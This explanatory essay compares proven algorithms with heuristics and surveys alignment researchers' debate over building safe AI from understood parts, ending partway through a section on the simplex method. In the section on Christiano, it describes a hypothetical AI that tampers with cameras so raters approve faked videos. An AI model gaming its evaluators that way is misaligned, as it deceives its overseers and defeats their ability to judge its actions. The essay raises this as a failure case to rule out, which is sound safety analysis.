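# Heuristic and well-understood algorithms in safe AI design, and whether theory can predict how effective heuristics behave

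## What makes an algorithm well understood or heuristic

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. Computer scientists can prove things about some algorithms, such as that the answer is always correct or that they never take more than a certain number of steps. People use many others because they work, though nobody can fully explain why. Modern artificial intelligence relies heavily on such methods. Its central tool is the neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights on examples until the network produces the right outputs. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that engineers still train these networks with methods found largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice.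 Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts this with rocketry and drug design, where reliable technology grew out of scientific understanding.

The contrast matters for AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people actually want. If a method that nobody fully understands produces a powerful system, the system's designers need some other reason to trust it, or a way to extend theory to cover the method.

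A *well-understood algorithm* has a proved statement of what it outputs and what computing resources it uses, under stated assumptions. This statement is called a *guarantee*, and it bounds the algorithm's behaviour only while the assumptions hold. A *heuristic* is a method people use because it works in practice, although some important property (its speed, its correctness or its internal workings) lacks a proof. The line between the two is not always sharp, as a small packing problem shows.

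### Packing a knapsack

A knapsack can hold a weight of 10. Item A weighs 6 and is worth 30. Items B and C each weigh 5 and are worth 24. Which items give the most valuable load?

The natural rule is greedy. It takes the item with the most value per unit of weight, then the next best, and stops when the next one does not fit. A is worth 5 per unit of weight, while B and C are each worth 4.8. The rule therefore takes A first, which leaves 4 units of room. Neither B nor C fits in that space, so the load is worth 30. But B and C together weigh exactly 10, so they would fit without A, and they are worth 48.

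The shortfall can be far worse than that. The lecture notes *Approximation Algorithms* (Chekuri and Fox, 2009) describe a case with two items and a knapsack of capacity 1,000. One item weighs 1 and is worth 2, and the other weighs 1,000 and is worth 1,000. The greedy rule takes the small item first because it has more value per unit of weight, and then has no room for the large one. It collects 2 out of a possible 1,000, and this fraction can be made as small as one likes by increasing the capacity along with the large item's weight and value.

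Dynamic programming avoids the mistake by recording every total that the items can produce within the limit. In *Greedy and Dynamic Programming for Approximation Algorithms*, Klein keeps these totals in a list of (weight, value) pairs, starting with (0, 0) for the empty knapsack. Item A adds (6, 30). Item B adds (5, 24), but A and B together weigh 11, so that combination is dropped. Item C, combined with B, adds (10, 48). The best value on the final list is 48. Klein proves by induction that after each item the list holds every weight and value that the items so far can produce within the limit, so the best value on the final list must be the optimum.

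Dynamic programming can take a long time to reach that certainty. Its running time grows with the number of items multiplied by the capacity. This is manageable for a capacity of 10, but a twenty-digit capacity could require around 10²⁰ steps per item, and each further digit multiplies the work by ten. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm efficient when its running time is *polynomial* in the length of its input, growing like n² or n³ rather than like 2ⁿ. Dynamic programming is not efficient in this sense for the knapsack problem. The problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient algorithm for every instance would also yield efficient algorithms for a huge family of other problems that nobody has yet solved efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

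When less than the optimum is acceptable, a simple change to the greedy rule guarantees at least half of it. The modified rule compares the greedy load with the first item that did not fit and keeps whichever is worth more. Klein's proof can be applied to the example by considering a knapsack that holds 11, just enough for A and B together. These items have the most value per weight and fill the knapsack completely, so no load in it can be worth more than their 54. A knapsack of 10 cannot hold more value than a knapsack of 11, so the true optimum is at most 54. Since 54 is the sum of 30 (the greedy load) and 24 (the item that did not fit), the larger of those two numbers must be at least half of 54, and therefore at least half the optimum. The same reasoning works for any list of items.

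On this particular knapsack the repair changes nothing. It compares 30 with 24 and keeps the same load as before. What has changed is what a user may count on: the original rule can collapse to a sliver of the optimum on some other input, and the repaired one cannot. (With the capacity of 1,000 it picks the large item and gets everything.)

An algorithm can also guarantee any chosen fraction of the optimum between a half and the whole. Both sets of lecture notes give a scheme that rounds the values coarsely and then runs dynamic programming on the rounded numbers. For n items and an acceptable loss ε, it reaches at least a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum in a number of steps that grows like n³/ε, so halving ε doubles the number of steps.

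Even the unrepaired greedy rule has a guarantee when every item is small. Chekuri and Fox show that if no item takes up more than a fraction ε of the capacity, plain greedy reaches at least 1 − ε of the optimum. A haulier whose parcels each take up at most 1% of the van's capacity will therefore lose at most 1% of the possible value by using it. So the greedy rule is a heuristic for knapsack problems in general, but a well-understood algorithm when all the items are small. Whether a method is heuristic or proved is a matter of degree, and it depends on the inputs and the property in question.

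### Terms for systems that learn

Suppose the haulier uses the greedy rule for a year on small parcels, gets nearly perfect loads, and then starts to carry furniture. The loads may now resemble the first example, where greedy gets 30 out of 48. A difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it meets in use is called a *distribution shift*, and the haulier faces one with a year of experience in place of training. The theorem's guarantee depends on the size of the items relative to the van, so the haulier can use it to work out in advance at what size the rule may start to do badly, which a year of good loads could not show.

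A *specification* is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The specification for the knapsack problem fits in one line: stay within the weight limit and make the total value as large as possible. Nobody has a specification for "do what people want". ARC, the Alignment Research Center, says its research needs, among other things, a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, even if the function is slow and impractical. Such a function matters for proofs because an algorithm proven to meet the wrong specification will reliably do the wrong thing.

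Learning systems work out a rule from examples, but more than one rule can fit the same examples. The numbers 2, 4, 8 fit the rule "double each time", which predicts 16, and also the rule "add two, then four, then six", which predicts 14. A learning method's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one solution among many that fit the data equally well. The same preferences can even outweigh fit. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) cites a theory of statistical inference which predicts that a simpler, less accurate model can sometimes be preferred to an accurate but more complex one.

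Two more terms apply to agents, which are systems that act in an environment and learn from what happens. For example, an agent may have 100 presses on a machine with two buttons. One button gives a point at every press and the other gives nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is which. Before it sees any data, it gives each of the two hypotheses a weight of one half. Those weights are its *prior*. The first press reveals which button gives points, and the agent presses that one from then on. It collects 99.5 points on average, compared with 100 if it had known the machine from the start. The missing half point is its *regret*, the expected utility that an agent loses by not knowing its environment from the start. Utility is a score for how well things go by the agent's goal.

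A *regret bound* is a proven upper limit on this loss, and it is the main kind of guarantee that theorists seek for learning agents. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, Byrnes uses a deliberately silly example to show how such a bound could become a safety guarantee. If the objective is "don't kill anyone", a proof that the system scores well on it is also a proof that the system will not kill many people. The difficult part is then specifying the objective.

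A guarantee also depends on its assumptions. If the machine is altered so that a first press on the wrong button disables both buttons for good, the average loss is 50 points out of 100. No algorithm can do better, because nothing distinguishes the buttons beforehand. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who works on a mathematical theory of agents, calls such irreversible mistakes traps. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) uses a similar pair of environments to show why ordinary regret bounds fail wherever traps are possible. The real world is full of traps, so a theorem that assumes them away may be correct and still not apply. Kosoy accepts that a proof gives no absolute confidence, but argues that it reduces the problem to becoming confident in the assumptions.

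### Three properties that can lack a proof

People may call a method heuristic because nobody has proved how fast it runs, how good its output is, or what it computes internally. A method can lack one of these proofs and have the others. The simplex method, a standard tool for planning under constraints, provably finds the best answer, but for decades nobody could prove why it was so fast. With greedy packing, only the quality of the output is in doubt, because the method provably runs fast and what it computes is clear.

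| Method | Running time | Quality of output | What it computes inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy packing | Provably short | Can be arbitrarily poor | Plain |
| Repaired greedy packing | Provably short | At least half the optimum | Plain |
| Dynamic programming | Bounded, but long for large capacities | Optimal | Plain |
| Trained neural network | No general proof that training will succeed in reasonable time | No general proof for new inputs | Mostly unknown |

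A trained neural network is heuristic in all three respects.

The first consideration is running time. The usual way to train a neural network is gradient descent, which finds the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error on the examples, moves all the weights a little that way, and repeats. In 1992 Blum and Rivest studied networks with just two hidden units and one output unit, each of which can only be on or off. They proved that deciding whether any weights make such a network classify a given set of examples correctly is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check (the theorem is restated in *The Mathematics of AI Winters*, 2026). *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) places the general training problem in a class that most experts believe to be harder than the NP-complete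 problems, and *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (2022) extends this to the simplest two-layer design.

Engineers train enormous networks every day, which is consistent with the hardness theorems because those theorems concern finding the exact optimum in the worst case. A practitioner may be content with weights that are merely good, and Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow left open whether finding those is also hard. Several groups have also proved that gradient descent does find optimal weights if the network is much larger than its dataset. The networks in use were far smaller than those proofs required, but *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) closed part of the gap with a proof that needs only about as many weights as there are training examples. Theory therefore gives some information about running time, but not enough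 for an engineer to know beforehand that a particular large training run will succeed.

People want a neural network to fit its training examples and also give good answers on inputs it has never seen. Classical learning theory provides guarantees about unseen inputs for simple models, but neural networks, according to Simon and colleagues, do better than the classical approaches can guarantee or explain. As a result, nobody can say where their success will stop. Nguyen notes that systems able to solve research-level mathematics have also stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A theory of what such systems learn should predict errors like this, which people now mostly discover when they occur.

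The inner workings are the oddest of the three, because anyone who has the file can read every weight and anyone who runs the training can record every step. Simon and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity. Gradient descent is a few lines of code that a person wrote and can follow. The trained network it produces is also an algorithm, but no person wrote it, and its billions of weights are not a description of what it does with its input. Klein's proof relies on such a description of dynamic programming (it lists every reachable total), but nobody has an equivalent for a large network.

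### Weak and strong feasibility

Kosoy describes more exactly how far theory falls short of practice, using how much computing a learning algorithm needs as the number of hypotheses grows. An algorithm is *weakly feasible* if its computing time is polynomial in the number of hypotheses it considers. It is *strongly feasible* if its computing time stays polynomial even for the full hypothesis space.

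The difference looks technical, but it is enormous. A hypothesis that takes n bits to write down is one of 2ⁿ possibilities. With 20 bits there are about a million, and a computer can check them one by one. With 300 bits there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the atoms in the observable universe, and 300 bits is a very short description of anything interesting. A weakly feasible algorithm may still go through the possibilities one at a time; a strongly feasible one has to do something cleverer. Think of a lock with 300 switches. If it gives no sign until every switch is right, there is nothing for it but to try the settings in turn. If each switch clicks when it reaches its correct position, 300 flips at most will open it. The number of settings is the same in both cases, and the second lock is easy only because it has structure that a method can exploit. (Dynamic programming for the knapsack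 has a similar limitation: its time is polynomial in the capacity as a number and exponential in the digits needed to write that number down.)

Theorists know a fair number of weakly feasible algorithms with good guarantees, but far fewer strongly feasible ones. Kosoy lists some efficient cases, such as learning to act in an environment with few possible states, but notes that these algorithms assume there are no traps, usually have no built-in preference for simple explanations, and are too limited to model the real world in any sophisticated way.

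Kosoy remarks that the gap in our theoretical understanding of deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, is closely related to the gap between weak and strong feasibility. Theorists know a good deal about which functions networks can represent and how much data is enough to pin a function down, but they can't explain why training is computationally feasible. Finding the exact weights is intractable in general, yet gradient descent finds good ones, so practical problems must differ from the worst case in some helpful way. Kosoy suspects that part of the explanation is hierarchy. The world comes in parts and scales that a learner can handle somewhat separately, and some successful network designs seem to exploit this. This is a plausible guess. A precise account of that structure would show which problems gradient descent can be relied on to solve, as the small-parcel theorem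 does for greedy packing.

### Two views of what theory can say about a heuristic

The optimistic view is that an effective heuristic must do qualitatively what a rigorous algorithm does, so we can learn about the heuristic from theory about the rigorous algorithm. For example, Kosoy claims in a reply to Byrnes that any reasonable algorithm that learns to act from rewards must have regret that vanishes in the limit relative to some natural prior. The claim covers algorithms that use deep networks, although nobody can yet describe the right prior for them.

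On the pessimistic view, alignment depends on details that a heuristic's success does not determine and its workings obscure. Two systems could then perform equally well on every test and still pursue different goals, with no theorem to distinguish them. Kosoy takes this view seriously too, and warns that "alignment is a small target", which designers will probably miss if they cannot explain an important part of the system's behaviour.

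## Why some researchers want safe AI built from understood parts, and what it costs

If alignment depends on details that good performance does not determine, one remedy is to build AI only from parts whose behaviour someone can explain. The best-known argument for this came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began studying the dangers of advanced AI well before the deep learning boom.

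Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argue that testing alone cannot show that a very capable system will reliably pursue good goals. They cite an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used evolutionary search to design a circuit that produces an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It passed its test, but presumably would have failed in a room without computers. A simulation that contained only the features the designers thought relevant would never have produced this design. A system more intelligent than its designers could find far stranger shortcuts, some of which could do great harm.

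Soares and Fallenstein therefore want designers to know exactly what problem a system should solve and exactly why that system will solve it. Work on the first question can start now, but the second has to wait for a practical design. They use chess to explain the value of answering the first. A programmer can describe perfect play as a tree that starts at the current position and branches for each legal move and reply until every line ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Working back from the ends gives the best move. No computer can build the whole tree, so real programs look some moves ahead and then estimate who is winning, for instance by counting pieces. Programmers who understand the tree know that the count is a substitute for the result of the full search. They can also work out when the count will mislead them, such as halfway through an exchange of queens, when one side is briefly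 a queen ahead.

Searching a tree of possible moves seems an obvious way to play chess now, but in 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because a position doesn't determine the next move the way one step in algebra determines the next. Claude Shannon described the idealised search in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to give general intelligence the kind of foundation that Shannon gave computer chess. They accepted that practical systems would use heuristics, and that engineers have often built things first and explained them later. But they argued that where mistakes can kill people, certain theoretical insights have to come before the system is built.

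Soares shared a related intuition that a black box can hide a confusion without resolving it. For example, a sensible person would give a probability of one in ten that some far-off digit of π, which nobody has computed, is a 7. Standard probability theory gives a mathematical fact a probability of either 0 or 1, so it doesn't explain why one in ten is sensible. A neural network trained to guess whether mathematical statements are true might guess well, but its engineer would still not know the rule for reasoning under this kind of uncertainty, and would have no grounds for expecting the network to follow it on unfamiliar statements. MIRI's researchers thought that mainstream AI research left many such confusions unresolved. If designers understood reasoning itself, they could say that a system takes an action for the same reason that an idealised person would. Without that explanation, MIRI's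 researchers found it hard to imagine what could justify calling a system aligned.

### Kosoy's reasons for rigour

Kosoy reached a similar conclusion through learning theory and gave three reasons for it in 2018. Humanity may get only one attempt, because a sufficiently powerful misaligned system could leave nobody able to correct the mistake. Experimental evidence is hard to extend to new systems without a theory that explains it. With so much at stake, the solution should be as reliable as people can make it before competing projects build unaligned AI.

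The point about evidence matters most, since it explains why years of successful tests might not be enough. In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy describes two ways an observed trend can fail. A system's behaviour may change abruptly once it passes some threshold, as water does at its boiling point, possibly with no sign of this in earlier measurements. Or engineers may switch to different algorithms, to which the old measurements don't apply. Someone who updates the trend line after each new result is always predicting only the next step, and may miss an abrupt change three steps later.

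Kosoy would keep experimental testing alongside theory as a further layer of defence. She would even allow heuristics in the final design, as long as their failure could not undermine the safety argument. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds that a theory can help people who never calculate anything with it. For example, an engineer who knows the concepts of heat, work and entropy can reason better about engines, even informally, than one who doesn't.

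These arguments show why a theory would be useful, but not that one exists. Kosoy's evidence that one does comes from evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for prehistoric life, yet people with those brains landed on the moon. If intelligence were a large set of unrelated tricks for particular problems, selection on prehistoric problems should have produced tricks that work almost nowhere else. A simple general method, if one exists, would also work on new problems such as spaceflight, and trial and error would have a fair chance of finding it.

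A possibility between these two is that intelligence consists of many innovations, each of which helps a little with a fairly wide range of tasks. The human body seems to be like this. No single principle explains why it can climb, throw and sew, but many of its features help with all three. Kosoy replies that the body does have a simple core, made up of a spine, jointed arms and legs, and hands with fingers. That core is enough for more or less everything people do physically, and the remaining details make it more efficient.

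The reply works only if efficiency is secondary, as Kosoy acknowledges. She expects only a few innovations to matter when theorists ignore polynomial differences in running time and logarithmic differences in regret. Ignoring these is reasonable in theory, but they matter to a company choosing between two AI systems, because a polynomial difference may mean that one takes a second and the other a century. So even if intelligence has a simple core, a messier system might outperform one built from that core alone.

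### Why others would rather align whatever works

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagreed with MIRI on this question for years, started from that competition. He wanted aligned AI to be *competitive*, meaning nearly as efficient as the other AI systems people could build. If it is much less efficient, people will use the others, and its guarantees won't protect anyone. Safety researchers are a small fraction of AI researchers, so they are unlikely to invent a better route to powerful AI than everybody else. Christiano therefore proposed finding a way to direct the most capable techniques, whatever they are, towards human values. If an unaligned system is competent because gradient descent found weights that score well on some measure of competence, researchers should look for a system that works for the same reason, with weights that score well on both competence and alignment.

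He also suspected that good reasoning may be messy, like biology. Biologists have a few large principles, such as evolution, but no short set of rules from which they could derive a liver. The history of AI offers some support. In the 1980s many researchers treated computer vision as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probabilistic models and control theory. By the 2010s deep learning had overtaken that work at recognising objects. Deep learning also displaced support vector machines, a way of learning to classify examples, in many uses, even though their mathematical theory was what Kosoy calls basically solved. A method can therefore be well understood and still be outperformed. That doesn't mean nobody can understand the method that outperforms it, and several of deep learning's successes may yet turn out to have simple explanations.

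Christiano's own method was theoretical, although this position sounds like an experimenter's. In 2021 he described it as alternating between proposing a training algorithm and looking for a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. For example, developers might train a model to predict what cameras will record after each possible action, ask people to rate the predicted videos, and have the AI choose the action whose video they rate highest. In the bad story, the model understands the world better than the raters do. Because a faked video can look better than anything that could really happen, the AI chooses an action that interferes with the cameras in a way no rater could notice. One such story is enough to reject the algorithm, even if nobody knows how likely the story is.

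Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy that survives this process at 25–50%. He did not expect a literal proof of safety, only convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a flaw. If no strategy survived, he hoped to learn why, because in his experience many technical problems are either solvable or impossible for a reason that someone can state. Distribution shift is an example of an impossible problem. If the inputs in use differ recognisably from those in training, the training data alone cannot determine which of the models that fit it will generalise. A clear obstruction of this kind would show researchers which assumption to add. It would also help persuade governments and companies that they need to coordinate, because aligned AI could not win on efficiency.

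MIRI and Christiano both wanted theory. MIRI wanted a theory of good reasoning from which to design a system, while Christiano wanted a theory of how to align systems that other people would design for other reasons. They agreed on one large problem. An AI will need rules of reasoning that carry over from tasks with quick feedback to tasks without it, such as judging the consequences of a policy over fifty years. Christiano mostly accepted that MIRI's approach suited this problem. A theorist might find an algorithm that discovers such rules safely but is too slow to use, and engineers might then train a fast network to imitate it.

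### Doubts about both programmes

The cryptographer Wei Dai thought both sides were too optimistic. He argued that an aligned AI needs everything an unaligned one needs, plus some representation of human values, or a person to consult, near the centre of its design. Developers must design, program and maintain these additions, protect them from attack, and preserve them through every later revision. An AI with a simple goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, requires none of this extra work.

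Dai also doubted that Christiano would find his clear obstruction. Efficient aligned systems almost certainly exist somewhere among all possible designs, so nobody can prove them impossible. But they may take far more time and money to build than unaligned ones, for many messy reasons that no theorem captures. If Dai is right, researchers could work for decades without finding either a solution or a proof that none exists.

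Dai also worried about the values themselves. People do not agree on what they would want after careful reflection, and philosophy has nothing like an experiment or a proof to settle the matter. Decades after theorists proposed expected utility, they still argue about how it applies to bargaining and what a prior is. Dai saw little reason to think either programme would supply the missing method in time. He did not want anyone to abandon the research, but he thought it unwise to rely on one approach, or even on these two.

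Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI could be made safe, raised a more direct doubt in a discussion with Kosoy about his own research agenda. He thought there was a considerable chance that no learning algorithm has strong guarantees, at least at human level. The familiar algorithms with regret bounds choose among options that somebody has listed in advance, like the two buttons in the earlier example. A human-level system has to invent concepts. To come up with entropy as a measure of information, for example, it would have to notice a suggestive pattern, try out ideas and keep the useful ones. Nobody can say beforehand how many such concepts there are or how hard each will be to find, so Byrnes could not see what a bound would look like.

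Kosoy answered that proving a theorem about all cases does not require anyone to imagine each one. AlphaGo's programmers could not have anticipated the strategies it found, and they didn't need to. She also regards human brains and deep learning as evidence that powerful learning algorithms exist. No algorithm can learn everything, so these must suit a particular range of problems, and because that range is very wide, it probably has a simple description. The remaining work is to find that description and prove the bounds.

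Byrnes pointed out that nobody has a performance guarantee for the brain or for AlphaGo. An algorithm's success shows that it works, but not that anyone can prove it does. He also raised a safety objection that applies even if Kosoy finds her proof. A system that invents concepts well probably does so deliberately, by directing its own attention and making plans. It will then score well on its objective only if its plans aim at that objective. Any proof of good performance would therefore have to include a proof that the system is aligned, and proving alignment is the problem the guarantee was meant to solve. Kosoy found this circular, because she could not see what the alignment step would state other than a guarantee of performance. They did not settle whether alignment must be solved by other means before performance can be guaranteed, as Byrnes holds, or whether proving the guarantee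 is how to solve it, as Kosoy holds.

### What a guarantee costs for a small image classifier

Image recognition offers a rough way to measure what is lost by using only understood parts. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, ships and lorries. A computer stores each pixel as three colour values from 0 to 255. A perturbation of 8/255 means an attacker may raise or lower each value by up to 8. People hardly notice the change, but it can make an ordinary neural network misclassify a cat as a lorry.

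Researchers report three accuracy figures for a network. *Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. *Accuracy under attack* is the share that it still labels correctly when the best available attack programs alter the images to cause errors. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which someone has proved that the label stays correct under every permitted change. Certified accuracy can never exceed accuracy under attack, because no valid proof can exist for an image on which an attack has succeeded. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore uses accuracy under attack as an upper limit on the certified accuracy that any verifier could establish.

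The best ordinary network compared in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) has a clean accuracy of 99.50%. The leading entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for networks that resist attack, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under the best known attack. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports 35.84% certified accuracy and 53.69% clean accuracy with a method called AD-CERT. The paper claims the best results for networks made of ReLU units (a common component, explained below), so some other design may do better.

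| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strongest known attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary network (Bunzel) | 99.50% | No figure | No figure |
| Leading attack-resistant network (RobustBench) | 93.68% | 73.71% | No figure |
| AD-CERT (Melis and colleagues) | 53.69% | At least 35.84% | 35.84% |

On 10,000 unaltered photographs, the ordinary network would make about 50 mistakes, the attack-resistant one about 630 and the certified one about 4,630. Anyone who didn't have to worry about attacks would choose the ordinary network, and few people would accept the certified one for any purpose. These differences are a measurable example of the competitiveness problem that worries Christiano.

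Bunzel compared 98 attack-resistant networks with the best ordinary one and found them 12.01 percentage points less accurate on average. Part of that gap comes from differences in network design rather than the defence. When he compared them with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the average gap shrank to 7.59 points. The ten most robust networks trail the best ordinary one by only 5.85 points. The loss is larger on harder tasks. With a hundred categories of image instead of ten, the average gap from the best ordinary network is 29.47 points.

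Certification adds protection against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The second entry on the RobustBench list shows why somebody might want that. It kept 75.28% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attack methods, which would have put it in first place, but a stronger attack brought the same network down to 73.10%. A new attack can always lower an accuracy measured this way, whereas a certified accuracy can only rise as verifiers improve.

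The certificate covers only small changes to individual colour values, not larger differences such as a cat photographed from an odd angle. For a new photograph, a verifier can prove that no small change would alter the network's answer, but not that the answer is right, since nobody has supplied the correct label. The certificate also doesn't explain how the network recognises cats.

### Where the accuracy goes

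Training a network to resist attack means reducing its worst-case loss, the largest error that any permitted change to an image can cause. Nobody can compute this quickly for a large network, so researchers trap it between two quantities that they can compute:

loss under a known attack ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss from a proved bound

*Adversarial training* works on the left-hand side. At each step, a program attacks the network, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to resist that attack. The resulting networks stay fairly accurate, but verifiers can rarely prove much about them. *Certified training* works on the right-hand side, usually with interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values each unit could take.

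A tiny network shows how interval arithmetic loses information. It has one input, x, which an attacker can set anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Two hidden units each output x, and the network subtracts the second from the first and adds 0.1. A positive result means the right label. The result is always 0.1, so the attacker cannot change the label. But interval arithmetic keeps only the range of each hidden unit, 0.4 to 0.6, so the difference could be anything from −0.2 to 0.2, and the result anything from −0.1 to 0.3. Because that range includes negative numbers, the method fails to certify the label as safe.

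This slack builds up from layer to layer. Certified training pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow, which leaves it less freedom to fit the photographs. Melis and colleagues note that, contrary to expectation, training with tighter bounds produces worse networks in practice than training with crude intervals. Earlier researchers suggested that tighter bounds make the loss jump as the weights change, which makes it hard to minimise.

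AD-CERT combines the two sides of the inequality. Melis and colleagues first train a "teacher" network adversarially. They then train a second network, of the same design, to give the same probabilities on an attacked image as the teacher gives on the clean one. The quantity they minimise is

(1 − α) × (disagreement with the teacher) + α × (loss from the interval bound)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the proved bound counts. This mixture is no longer a bound on the worst-case loss, so the training method is itself a heuristic. The certificates remain valid all the same, because a separate verifier checks the finished network and its proofs do not depend on how anybody chose the weights.

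### Why exact verification is hard

A *ReLU* unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In 2017 Katz and colleagues, who built the verifier Reluplex, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has a permitted input that breaks a given property.

Take a logical puzzle that consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause at once. This problem, called satisfiability, is the classic NP-complete problem. Now turn each variable into a network input that can lie anywhere between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and add up two kinds of penalty:

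- For the clause above, use ReLU(c − a − b). Among true-or-false inputs it equals 1 when c is true and both a and b are false, which is the only combination that breaks the clause. It equals 0 for all the others. Every other clause has a similar unit.
- For each variable, use a − ReLU(2a − 1). This equals a or 1 − a, whichever is smaller, so it is 0 only when a is exactly 0 or exactly 1.

No penalty is ever negative, so the total reaches 0 only if every input is a clean true or false and no clause breaks. A verifier that could always decide whether the total stays above 0 would therefore solve every such puzzle. The network needs just one hidden layer, and the permitted inputs form the same kind of box as the permitted changes to a photograph. (Finding a bad input may be hard, but checking one is easy: run the network on it. That is why the problem is NP-complete and no harder.)

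The same asymmetry applies to attackers and verifiers, because an attacker needs only one bad input while a verifier has to rule out all of them. A *complete* verifier can do this by checking each combination of ReLU states. Each unit is either on or off, and fixing every unit's state makes the network a linear function, which standard methods handle quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, like the lock with 300 switches. An *incomplete* verifier avoids this by using approximate bounds, but may fail to certify images that are safe. Melis and colleagues explain that the best current verifiers combine the two by computing approximate bounds first, then splitting a unit into its on and off cases only where the bounds are inconclusive.

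Like the theorems about training, this one concerns the worst case and does not show that every network is hard to verify. In the tiny example above, a verifier would quickly establish that both hidden units are always on, and the correct answer would follow by simple algebra. Designers can choose networks that are easy to verify, and certified training is an attempt to do that. The accuracy figures show how much accuracy has been lost so far by doing this, for a property that anyone can specify in one line.

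It is less clear how much this counts against MIRI's approach. The figures measure how hard it is to prove something about a network that gradient descent produced and nobody understands. MIRI hoped for systems whose designers would know from the start why they work, and proofs about those might be far easier. Nobody can make the comparison, because nobody has built such a system that rivals deep learning at recognising photographs, let alone at general reasoning.

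### How the positions have moved

Kosoy told Petillo that by May 2024 MIRI had turned to public outreach and policy, because its leaders believed that dangerous AI was too close for the theory to be finished in time. This judgement about timing does not weaken their reasons for wanting a theory, or mean that they agree with Christiano that messy systems can be made safe without one.

Kosoy did not follow them. She expected AI capable of threatening humanity to be several decades away, and argued that even a successful policy of delay only provides time that somebody must then use. She still preferred to use it for theory, which she thought could affect real systems in three ways. Researchers might explain deep learning well enough to connect that explanation to her theory of agents. They might invent new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they might prove things about simple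 algorithms and argue by analogy to the heuristic ones, as engineers already do with deep Q-learning, a neural-network version of a simpler method that has a mathematical theory. The first and third accept that the working system may be messy, which brings her closer to Christiano than their original dispute suggests. Her argument depends heavily on her timetable, though, because all three routes look long if only a few years remain.

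There has been some progress on the theory, but it is limited in scope. Kosoy wrote a master's thesis on regret bounds for agents whose hypotheses only partly describe the world. Each hypothesis allows a set of probabilities, and the agent chooses its actions assuming the worst of them. This approach suits a world too complicated for any agent to model completely. The thesis covers a version of linear bandits, in which an agent repeatedly picks an option whose average payoff depends in a simple way on its features. Such an agent does not have to plan ahead, so the result is still far from the human-level learner that Byrnes had in mind.

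Some institutional support now goes to theory about the networks that people actually train. *Learning Theory*, a research area in the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, concerns how training and inductive bias shape a system's behaviour in new settings, and how developers could use that knowledge to control it. This is close to Christiano's focus on systems selected for their capability, and to MIRI's standard of explaining why a system should keep behaving well in untested settings.

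## Three effective heuristics that theory later explained

As with deep learning, people relied on the simplex method, SAT solvers and belief propagation before they could explain why they worked so well. Planners began using the simplex method in the 1940s to make the best use of limited resources. Chip designers use SAT solvers to look for errors in circuits, and communications engineers use belief propagation to recover messages from noisy signals. Theorists later explained part of each method's success. The simplex method and SAT solvers give provably right answers whenever they finish, so only their speed needed explaining, whereas belief propagation can give wrong answers.

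### The simplex method

*Linear programming* means choosing the best amounts of several things when profits, costs and the use of limited resources all grow in proportion to those amounts. Suppose a workshop earns 10 on each table and 1 on each stool. A table takes 20 hours of work and a stool takes one. The workshop has 100 hours a week and can sell at most one table. On a graph with tables on one axis and stools on the other, the possible plans fill a four-sided shape whose corners are no furniture, one table, one table with 80 stools, and 100 stools.

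Some corner is always at least as good as every other plan, so the simplex method checks only corners. It starts at one, moves along an edge to a neighbouring corner with a higher profit, and stops when no neighbour is better. Because the shape has no dents, a corner with no better neighbour is provably the best plan overall.

When several neighbours are better, the method needs a *pivot rule* to choose between them. George Dantzig, who introduced the method in 1947, used a rule that adds whatever earns most per unit. In the workshop example, this rule first adds the table, for a profit of 10. It then fills the remaining 80 hours with stools, raising the profit to 90, and finally replaces the table with 20 more stools, raising the profit to 100. This takes three moves and visits every corner, though a single move could have gone straight to 100 stools. The greedy rule for packing a knapsack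 makes the same mistake, but it never removes an item, so it can't undo a bad choice as the simplex method can.

In 1972 Klee and Minty showed that this detour can be enormous. The lecture notes *How fast is the Simplex method?* give a version of their construction, and the workshop is its two-product case. With three products, the profit climbs through 100, 900, 1,000, 9,000, 9,100 and 9,900 before it reaches 10,000, though a single well-chosen move would again have been enough. Each extra product doubles the number of corners, and Dantzig's rule leads through all of them, so n products take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. For 50 products that is about 10¹⁵ moves, or 36 years for a computer that makes a million moves a second. These problems are called Klee–Minty cubes because their shape is a slightly squashed n-dimensional cube.

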